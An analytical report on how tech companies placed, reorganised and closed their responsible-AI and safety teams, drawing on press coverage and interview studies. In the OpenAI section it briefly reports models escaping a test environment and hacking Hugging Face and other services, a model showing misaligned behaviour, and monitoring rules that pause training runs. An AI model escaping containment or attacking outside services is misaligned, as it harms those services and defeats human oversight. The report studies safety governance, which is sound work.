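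A review led Google to restrict Imagen and Parti, two of its models that turn text into pictures. The reviewers saw that realistic images of people could be used for deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked the models from generating people at all, even in early internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such block. After researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could detect the photorealistic ones, Google began to allow pictures of people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic. It also decided against releasing Imagen to the public without further safeguards, partly because the model tended to depict people with lighter skin.

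Google chose this example for its own report, so it is probably one of the better ones, but the contrast with Bing Image Creator is still useful. In the same year, staff at both companies warned about the dangers of similar products. Google held its model back, while Microsoft launched. Placement might explain the difference, since Google's reviewers came under compliance and Microsoft's ethics team came under the AI organisation. The market might also explain it, because Microsoft was trying to take search users from Google and had more to gain from moving first. The harms also differed, since Microsoft's memo concerned the imitation of artists and Google's reviewers worried mainly about images of people.

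Demand for reviews then rose quickly. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, mostly of products and features based on generative AI. It also describes plans to spread the work across functions and make AI reviews part of the company's general risk management. Some product areas already had their own review processes.

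In January 2024 Google split its responsible AI innovation team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, left suddenly and that 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. It mentions no layoffs. Google said the change brought the team to the centre of its trust and safety efforts and that the work would continue, but employees questioned how reviews would now happen.

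The case only partly supports the prediction that legal and compliance teams are the safest. Nearly everyone seems to have kept a job, and most of the staff stayed within the same broad category of placement, since a global affairs division is a policy division. But the unit lasted only a year or two in the compliance office and broke up just after its busiest year. Its heavy workload didn't mean that other departments depended on it. Most product teams at Google did not have to seek the reviewers' guidance, so many of them could have launched without it.

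Google also had separate research teams working on responsible AI, and far less is known about what happened to them. Google put these teams under one executive, Marian Croak, in February 2021 (Grant and Bass, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, 2021). Three months later, Croak announced a plan to double the company's AI ethics research staff. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), a former member of the Ethical AI team said that this "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said the teams were still growing. The Financial Times later reported that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, but a spokesperson told Bove that the report was inaccurate. Without headcounts from before and after the reported cuts, it's impossible to tell whether the teams shrank, or by what proportion.

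### Twitter and Twitch

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team is the strongest evidence that influence may not protect jobs. It audited the company's algorithms for bias and other harms. Twitter's *Introducing responsible machine learning initiative* describes the team as working across the company and leading a group drawn from research, product, and trust and safety. TechPoint's *The importance of tech ethics* adds that the team had moved from isolated research to working alongside product teams. It was probably a central team with unusually good access to products.

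The team used that access well. Gizmodo (2022) reports that Twitter stopped using its automatic image-cropping algorithm after the team's researchers found evidence that it was racially biased. Their finding led the company to withdraw part of a working product, whereas Microsoft may or may not have made the changes that Bing's researchers proposed.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company dismissed all but one member of the team. Members had expected the cuts and, according to Bove, had rushed to publish months of research before Musk took over. The company told all staff by email that the wider layoffs were an effort to put Twitter on "a healthy path", and Musk was also looking for large savings on infrastructure. The company eliminated its human rights team in the same round, and it also cut moderation staff.

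Gizmodo put Twitter's planned layoffs at around half of roughly 7,500 employees. Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 3,700 out of 7,000, or 53%. The team's relative cut (the percentage of the team laid off divided by the percentage of the company laid off) was therefore close to 2, about the highest possible when half the company is laid off.

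The case is less damaging than it looks to the theory that dependence protects a department. That protection requires executives to know which departments the others rely on, and a new owner can hardly have found out in the first week. The team's position was also weak before the sale. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, a 2021 interview with the team's leaders, observed that any executive or board member could fairly easily argue against doing the work at all. The cropping case earned the team respect, but no product at Twitter would have stopped running without the team.

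The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. The team's size, its place in the company and any stated reason for the cut are unknown, so the case adds to the list of closures but provides no evidence about where such a team should sit.

### What the press record leaves out

Six closures are a small sample, and the facts about them are incomplete. The evidence is also weaker than the number of articles suggests, because many articles rely on the same few reports. Most accounts of Meta's Responsible Innovation team repeat one Wall Street Journal story, coverage of the break-up of its Responsible AI team goes back to The Information, and coverage of Twitch comes from the Financial Times.

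Journalists are also more likely to notice the closure of a central team than of an embedded group, because a central team has a name and often a leader whom reporters know. If a product director dismisses the one analyst who tested for bias, the press may not report it. Suppose companies closed ten central teams and ten embedded groups, and the press reported eight of the central closures but only two of the embedded ones. Anyone relying on news reports would think central teams closed four times as often.

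Teams that survived are even harder to find. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI appears in this record mainly because a neighbouring team closed. Reporters had little reason to cover central offices that kept all their staff through the downturn, and nobody can calculate a closure rate without counting those offices. Three closures would be 30% of ten central offices but only 3% of a hundred. A useful study would list every responsible AI team that existed in January 2022 and track what happened to each.

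Even that list might not isolate the effect of placement, because a team's placement and its power tend to go together. Microsoft's surviving office wrote rules, while most of the closed teams gave advice, did audits or offered reviews that product groups could often skip. None of the closed teams is known to have had a binding veto.

In the table, "unknown" means that public reports give no reliable figure, and the relative cuts are rough.

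| Team | Placement | Size | Outcome for unit, people and duty | Stated reason | Company-wide cut | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | AI organisation; central or embedded | About 30 in 2020; about 7 after October 2022 | Unit closed in March 2023; most people had already moved; duty passed to product teams and the surviving office | Put the work into product teams | 10,000 jobs, about 5% | 20 for the last seven; 0.4 to 4.7 on wider counts |
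| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Probably legal | Unknown | Unit and duty survived; Microsoft says it grew | Does not apply | The same 5% | Unknown |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Probably central | About 24 | Unit closed in September 2022; most people moved; duty unclear | Separate teams for specific issues | 13%, two months later | 7.7 for the unit; 0 to 3.5 for people |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Central AI organisation, then Social Impact | 30, then nearly 40, then about 25 | Unit broke up in November 2023; most remaining people moved to generative AI; duty unclear | Bring staff closer to core products | About 25% over two rounds | About 1.5 before the break-up |
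| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Probably central, close to product teams | Unknown | Unit closed in November 2022; all but one person lost their jobs; duty unclear | Company-wide cost cutting | About 50% | Close to 2 |
| Twitch, ethical AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unit closed in March 2023; people lost their jobs; duty unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Compliance, then trust and safety | Unknown | Unit split in January 2024; 90% of people moved; Google says the duty continues | Bring the team to the centre of trust and safety | About 12,000 jobs, a year earlier | Unknown |

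## How growing AI companies have moved their safety teams since 2024

Most of the AI ethics closures between 2022 and 2024 came during layoffs, so a shortage of money could explain any of them. It explains much less well what OpenAI and Google did with their safety teams afterwards. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later. By August 2026 it was preparing for a stock market listing that might value it at $1 trillion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Week's *Google* (2026) put Google's planned spending for 2026 at $205 billion.

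Even rich AI companies can run short of time and computing power, and safety work uses both. A careful test can delay a launch and take up computers that could be training the next model. Pfeffer's argument that power matters most when a resource is scarce and important may therefore apply even where there is plenty of money for salaries.

### OpenAI's closures

In late 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Within three years OpenAI had closed or reorganised all three, along with two other teams.

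| Date | Team | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Moved the researchers into the wider research organisation |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the work people do | Closed the team |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone | Closed the team and moved its seven members elsewhere |
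| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Releasing models safely | Placed it under a new vice president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Divided the work by subject, but denies closing the team |

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This made the team look well protected, but no other department needed results for its own work from a team which studied how to control systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI dissolved the team after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

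Many other safety researchers left the company. Fortune (2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone by August 2024. If the estimate is right and OpenAI hired few replacements, AGI safety staff's share of the growing workforce fell to roughly a quarter of what it had been. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Most of those who left seem to have resigned.

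The next two closures also involved a leader's exit. AGI Readiness closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" when the team closed and resigned five months later. A team built around one prominent researcher may be easy to close once that person has gone. A leader could also leave because the team is losing influence, and Leike appears to have done so, judging by his parting message.

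OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably mattered less than its name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its job as promoting the company's mission. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo thought it probably was, but the technical research on making models follow human intentions belonged to a separate Alignment team, whose work *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI has given up safety work. All seven members moved to other teams.

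Executives outside safety also left OpenAI. In about a month in the summer of 2026, the company lost its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and chief executive Sam Altman's deputy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* links these exits to preparations for the stock market listing. The heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist left in the same period, so some of the turnover in safety may have been part of a wider turnover among executives.

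### Safety teams under a research executive

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, a vice president of research who already led the company's alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

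This makes OpenAI's safety staff embedded by the definition used for the other companies, because they answer to research managers. It is harder to judge how much changed, since neither Zeff nor The Next Web names the executive Heidecke had reported to. OpenAI gave its safety teams to Glaese, an alignment specialist, rather than to someone who had only built products.

Chen argued for the change on grounds of speed and access. According to the memo, "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen said in a statement to Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

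Two years earlier, after OpenAI folded Superalignment into its research organisation, several outside AI safety experts had made a similar point. They told Aaron Holmes of The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake all along, because it could create "an us-versus-them dynamic". The safety team would then presumably get less information and goodwill from colleagues.

Critics of the merger worry about what happens when safety staff and researchers disagree. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, pointed out that Glaese reports to Chen. Appeals against her decisions therefore go to the executive responsible for producing better models. The critics' main argument, according to The Next Web, is that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports directly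 to the company's top leadership.

A separate reporting line to the top is only useful if the people at the top are independent too. Holmes noted that OpenAI's 2024 structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. In May of that year, the company also created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board.

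The shorter release cycle in Chen's memo strengthens both arguments. If a safety team needs three weeks to test a finished model, testing takes up about an eighth of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week one. On the shorter cycle, safety staff who join at the start can save a lot of time. But executives on a six-week schedule will also be less patient with anyone who wants a delay, so staff who object need more protection from them.

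To compare the two effects, an outsider would need to know when safety staff first saw each model and what happened to their objections. OpenAI hasn't published either for the periods before and after July. It launched GPT-5.6 in the week of Heidecke's announcement, although it acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. The safety staff evidently found the problem, but the launch came too soon to be much evidence about the new structure. Gizmodo noted at the time that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut back its safety procedures to release products faster.

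### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. According to the newspaper's account, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI gave responsibility for each subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before its listing.

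OpenAI rejected the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety.

The two accounts agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. FameSystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to other work. That detail comes from an IT company's blog, which drew on the Financial Times. If it is right, OpenAI kept the staff and the safety work, and the remaining dispute is whether several specialists who share a boss but have no leader of their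 own still count as a team.

This division matters if someone has to combine the specialists' results. A model could fall just short of OpenAI's danger threshold in biology, hacking and self-improvement. Each specialist could correctly report that it passed, and only someone who compared all three results would notice that it was close to the limit in every area. Constantin thought that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. On OpenAI's account, Jain presumably has that view, but she also runs the company's other safety teams, whereas the head of Preparedness could concentrate on catastrophic risks.

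Preparedness had been losing its separate standing since at least August 2024. By then OpenAI had removed the team's leader and put it under Safety Systems. In April 2025 the next head, Candela, stepped down to work on healthcare as a self-described intern. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI had by then brought "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who left the company in July 2026. So even if the Financial Times is right that the team was closed, the closure ended a long process, and July's merger with research can't be the whole cause.

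### The pause in training

The best evidence about influence after these moves comes from August 2026. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This was the first time it had paused development over safety. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, were still on hold.

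OpenAI had also found that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous models. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent.

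The pause suggests that safety work still had some influence at OpenAI after its reorganisations. Within weeks of the merger, a safety finding delayed the company's most important work. The new safeguards will also increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%, a large increase for a company short of computing power.

It's much less clear that the new placement led to the pause. A written rule required the pause, and OpenAI had adopted the rule before it merged safety with research. The attack had also given executives a strong reason to follow the rule. After losing control of its own models, OpenAI would probably have taken a cybersecurity warning seriously whether it came from a central office, a research group or its lawyers. OpenAI hasn't said which staff made the assessment or whether any executive resisted it.

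The new monitoring rules may have a more lasting effect. When automated monitors detect worrying behaviour, they must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so a safety researcher who is unsure doesn't have to persuade a vice president to pause.

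If OpenAI's safety staff use this power, they are a useful test of whether a veto protects the people who hold it. A record of how often they stop a run, and for how long, would show whether they use it. However, OpenAI wrote the rule that gives them this power and can change it.

### Google's move in the opposite direction

While OpenAI was putting safety staff under research, Google was moving some of its own out of its AI lab, Google DeepMind. In early September 2026, it transferred a team of roughly 90 people from the lab, which builds its Gemini models, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation.

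The AI responsibility team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect the people who use them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an internal email and staff message boards. Team members feared that moving out of DeepMind would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to test. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

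In April 2024, Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams in Google's research division were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In 2026, Google moved 90 people in the opposite direction. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products. It isn't clear how many of the 90 had also moved in 2024.

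Neither explanation deserves much weight, though both are reasonable, because a company can nearly always describe a transfer as bringing a team closer to something. It matters more which colleagues the team moved away from, and here it was the developers whose models it tested.

The Google staff expected to lose both access to developers and independence, although in theory a team gains independence when it moves away from developers. Global affairs doesn't have to release Gemini on time, but it does have to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, so a finding that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon would be unwelcome there too. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports a similar worry among some members of Google's earlier Responsible Innovation team, which moved into the division's compliance unit in 2022. They feared that their work would focus more on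 protecting Google and less on protecting consumers.

The practical change may have been smaller than it sounds. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a profile of a DeepMind vice president and former general counsel, lists legal affairs, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance among the teams under Lue. If the responsibility team was one of these, it already belonged to a legal and policy group, and the transfer took it out of the laboratory but kept it under the same kind of leadership. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a brief and unsourced summary, says that the team kept its access to DeepMind's computers and that other teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in the laboratory. If so, DeepMind still has embedded safety staff, and the company's overall arrangement looks more like a hybrid.

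Google may also have cared little about where safety staff should sit. In August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced changes to DeepMind's leadership, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, links the upheaval at DeepMind to its trouble keeping up with competitors. A parent company that wants its laboratory to concentrate on building models might move many other functions, including safety, out of it. The refused transfers fit this explanation, since a company clearing out a laboratory wouldn't let people stay by changing teams. They would also fit a deliberate attempt to keep critics away from the developers.

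There is no public evidence yet of how the move affected the team's influence. If the staff's fears were right, the team should now receive new models later than it did in DeepMind, and more of its best researchers should leave. Its jobs may well be safer, since policy divisions have legal and political work even in a downturn. Organisation theory predicts this pattern for teams placed in legal or policy divisions, but a few months in a rich company can't show whether the team would survive budget cuts.

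### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The day before OpenAI's statement, the researchers published a letter they had sent to its leaders. They said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

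Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers did with the information and what the policy allowed. Other employees are in much the same position, so even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals could make researchers share less when they aren't sure what is safe to discuss.

The case also shows that no internal placement protects a reviewer whose disagreement is with the company itself, because the company employs the staff of the central office, the product teams and the legal department. A central budget does protect her from an angry product director. Three dismissals are not evidence that any of these placements is safer than another.

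### Assessors from outside the company

Companies can get around this limit by bringing in outsiders. AI developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outside groups test, among other things, whether the model would deceive people or undermine human oversight. These testers usually examine a model but see little of the company itself.

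No manager at the developer writes these testers' performance reviews. METR, which assesses the risks of new AI models, also accepts no payment for this work, although OpenAI and other developers have given it access to their models and the means to run them. It occasionally evaluates released models without the developer's involvement, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

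A developer could also seat outside assessors among its own staff. They would hear about problems as early as an embedded analyst does, but would not answer to anyone at the company. They would be more independent than an analyst paid from a separate budget, but employees may likewise say less to someone who can publish what they say. OpenAI's employees have more reason than most to be careful after October's dismissals.

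Outside assessors' influence depends on whether executives care what they report, so it should be greatest when customers, investors or regulators are paying attention. It also depends on access, which the company controls. A developer that dislikes one report can refuse to share its next model before release, and an assessor who can test the model only afterwards cannot delay the launch.

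## What interviews and surveys say about influence in each placement

Many in-house safety and ethics staff, like outside assessors, depend on the people they review to give them timely access, judging by what these staff have told researchers.

The broadest summary of this research is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, published in August 2026. Its nine authors, five of them at Microsoft Research, started from 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The resulting 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do responsible AI work in industry date from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops.

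About three-quarters of the papers (more than 120) report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described badly understaffed teams that had to fit their work into product teams' timelines and budgets. Company leaders tended to resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The complaint appears in both the earliest and the latest papers, even though companies created more specialist jobs, written policies and oversight committees in between.

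A finding reported in three-quarters of papers may not hold at three-quarters of companies, because a few large American companies employ many of the people researchers want to interview, and several papers may describe the same employer. Researchers also tend to ask about obstacles, so people who agree to be interviewed will talk about them. Some findings rest on very few papers. For example, the review describes design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI as often "fragile", but cites only three studies, two of which are among the four interview studies that bear most directly on placement.

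Only two of the 161 papers in the review report controlled experiments. Companies are unlikely to let researchers assign ethics staff to departments at random, so nearly all the evidence on influence is what practitioners say about it. Most of that evidence also concerns older kinds of AI. There is little interview evidence yet on the reorganisations at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the review calls for research inside them.

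Rakova and colleagues did their interviews in late 2019, well before the layoffs. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, spoke mainly to current and former AI ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 or more employees. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed people during the layoffs, including some who had already lost their jobs. *Trust and Transparency in AI* covers a wider range of occupations and is the only one of the four studies based outside the United States.

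| Study | Interviews | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Late 2019 | Staff of 19 organisations; 21 of the 26 lived in the US |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Published in 2023 | Mostly AI ethics staff; four people worked in machine learning without an ethics role |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | February to July 2023 | Mostly engineers, product managers and researchers at eight companies; no legal or policy teams |
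| *Trust and Transparency in AI* | 15 | Published in 2025 | Professionals in Ireland and the UK; nobody from a legal or compliance team |

### Central teams and the search for products

A central team's first problem is that product teams may not consult it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He thought that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product group already had its own standards and launch reviews. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are far too few to estimate how many product managers know of such teams, but product managers are the people who would have to request a review.

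Product teams that do know about the ethics team can still ignore it. A former engineer told the same researchers that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Reviewers need support from someone at that level even when their salaries are secure.

Besides her salary, the central reviewer may need money for tests. Testing a model for bias can require a new dataset, or people to relabel an old one. When the company had set aside no funds for this, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay for it from their project budgets. In the imagined company with the applicant-ranking tool, she could have a secure job and still need the product director's money to find out whether the tool was unfair.

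One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had worked on a team that served every product group using AI. The team had its own product managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product", so its members had to look for products to work on. Across the study, the product teams that agreed to take part were often those whose members had a personal interest in ethics and time to spare. These teams are unlikely to have the riskiest products, since a group rushing to release something new has the least time to spare.

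Ethics staff also chose projects partly to win support for their own team. They favoured popular products, where they could say they had helped many users, and easy fixes in minor products, where they could try out a method at little risk. Both choices make sense for a team worried about its survival, but they may not lead it to the worst harms.

The one real advantage of central teams is that they can build a tool once and give it to everyone. At some companies they added fairness measures to the platform that engineers used to test changes, so engineers saw the effects on fairness next to those on business results. This reaches product teams that would never ask for advice, but it doesn't make them act on what they see. One interviewee said that getting a measure onto the platform was one thing but "having people take action on it is another".

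The study found that in most of the work it covered, ethics staff had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems, because measurement doesn't interfere with anything the product team wants. They had much less control over fixing the problems, and many admitted they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions.

### Staff inside product and engineering groups

Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams inside product or engineering organisations, such as the groups that ran machine-learning infrastructure or internal tools. From there, the teams heard more about product groups' plans and could base their quarterly goals on which upcoming products looked riskiest. Organisation theory predicts this early access for embedded staff.

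But these teams were less embedded than their reporting lines suggest. An ethics team in the infrastructure group answers to an engineering manager, but it is still an outsider to the group that builds the applicant-ranking tool. It may hear about the tool early, but it has no authority over the launch, and its own manager may be under the same pressure to release products. Microsoft's ethics and society team was in much the same position.

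Even staff who worked closely with a product team had very different experiences. An applied scientist told the researchers that the members of one ethics team had joined several product groups for intensive projects, each time at a different stage and with different resources and access to information. Some product teams did not give them access to the version of the system that customers would use, so they could test it properly only by writing scripts that collected its output from outside. On one major launch, they were told that they had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

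The same scientist also described a partial success before the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team was most worried about some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse, and wanted to restrict them. The product team saw this function as a selling point and refused to limit it, but accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system.

The scientist found such compromises frustrating, yet thought it right that product managers should make the final decision. Several other interviewees also saw their job as supplying good information. By contrast, participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted a veto that nobody could overrule. The difference may come from who attended, because the workshop attracted people from universities, government and civil society as well as companies. People who work alongside product teams may also come to share those teams'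 view of who should decide. If so, asking embedded staff whether they have enough influence will make their influence look greater than it is.

Embedded staff also have to justify their work in the product team's terms. In 2019, practitioners in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their results as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), even when these measures didn't fit. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had to look for proof that his employer, which made its money from users' engagement, would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down. He didn't think he had seen any while he was there.

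Many ethics staff present ethical problems as product defects. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make something better. Practitioners in both 2023 studies found that this worked, and some sincerely saw little difference between an ethical product and a good one.

Arguing from product quality works best for problems that affect many users. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about a plan to promote better local content for people who wanted to take part in civic life. The product team was sceptical because so little of its content was local civic content that the project wouldn't affect its main goals. In the imagined company, an analyst who made this argument would face the same difficulty if only a small share of applicants had a long career break.

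### Borrowing the lawyers' authority

The strongest evidence for placing responsible AI teams in legal or compliance departments is that nearly everyone wants the lawyers' support. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the need to prepare for regulation was ethics staff's most effective argument for changing what product teams did. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer saying that a regulation required something would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Privacy and civil rights laws had led some companies to set up well-funded teams to document their models or reduce bias in ad delivery.

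*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports the same tactic in several other studies. It seems to work especially well in companies with an established legal or compliance function, where executives are used to paying for protection against legal risk. The expectation of a law has often been enough for companies to write policies, create posts and fund the work.

However, most of the people who described this tactic did not work in a legal department. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately left legal and policy teams out of their study, so their evidence shows ethics staff in product and engineering relying on the lawyers' authority. An embedded analyst who can get a lawyer's support with one email has both early access and legal backing. Moving into the legal department might lose her the early access without adding much legal backing.

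Legal authority is also limited to what the law covers. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if there was no near-term legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another interviewee had worked on transparency and on explaining AI decisions before the team's goals shifted to compliance. This person said the work now served the company and its regulators, not "the people who are actually going to be using these products".

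That last account is the closest thing in these studies to a before-and-after comparison, and it resembles what happened to Meta's Responsible AI team. But it compares tasks, and the researchers don't say whether the team's reporting line changed. The narrowing may therefore result from compliance work, regardless of where in the company the people doing it sit.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* describes compliance less favorably. Ten of its 15 participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some departments treated compliance as someone else's job, and some participants thought the supplier of an AI system was accountable for it. The compliance team may therefore have a duty it lacks the technical knowledge to carry out, while the people who have that knowledge don't accept responsibility.

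A senior data analyst in the study described how finance and insurance companies can make decisions when reducing a model's bias may also reduce profit. Analysts prepare several options with different trade-offs between the two, and senior leaders choose among them, mainly based on their financial targets. A compliance officer who checks the documents afterward is too late to influence the choice.

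Participants also questioned how independent compliance work is. Staff bonuses often depended on company goals such as getting a system certified, which gave employees a reason to assess it favorably. Some outside auditors talked to the company about problems before writing anything official. So removing the product director's control over a reviewer's salary may achieve little if the reviewer's bonus still depends on the product passing.

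Nobody in the study worked in legal or compliance. Six of the participants worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and three in data analytics. The study therefore mostly reflects the views of departments that have to fill in compliance forms, and compliance staff might well describe the same disagreements differently.

### When a review becomes compulsory

Some central teams solved the problem of unaware or uninterested product managers by making their review compulsory. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that ethics staff at first had to go around "banging on virtual doors" to tell product teams about a new review process. Senior leaders later required the review before release, alongside those for privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams then expected it, so they had to think about possible harms beforehand.

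In the more developed systems, departments divided the work. Legal and policy teams identified high-risk products, and ethics staff examined the product team's documents and test results. The product team then had to make essential changes before release, but could leave changes that took longer for later versions. This arrangement is close to the hub-and-spoke model, and it gives the central team a reliable way to learn about products without depending on personal contacts.

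Formal review processes were still uncommon in the early 2020s. Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described one in which every product needed an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses, and most of that minority liked it. Companies have adopted more formal policies since then, but the 161-study review finds that dedicated review boards for algorithms are still fairly rare and that those that exist often lack clear authority or resources.

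Compulsory review guarantees that reviewers see a product, but they may still be unable to stop it. The scientist who heard that the team's findings wouldn't matter worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

In 2019, Rakova and colleagues had already identified many parts of this system as helpful practices that were not yet widespread. Their list includes internal review boards, ways to escalate a problem to management, and clear responsibility at each stage of a product's life. It also includes jobs that cross departmental boundaries, whether the person works across product groups, sits inside one, or works closely with legal or policy staff. Because the list groups these arrangements together, it supports combining placements but not preferring one over another.

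### Reorganisations, layoffs and missing witnesses

Without formal power, ethics staff rely heavily on people they know. They learn who has influence on a product team, which engineers are sympathetic and how often they can ask for a favour. A reorganisation can make much of this knowledge useless in a day. An intern Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his team had already tried.

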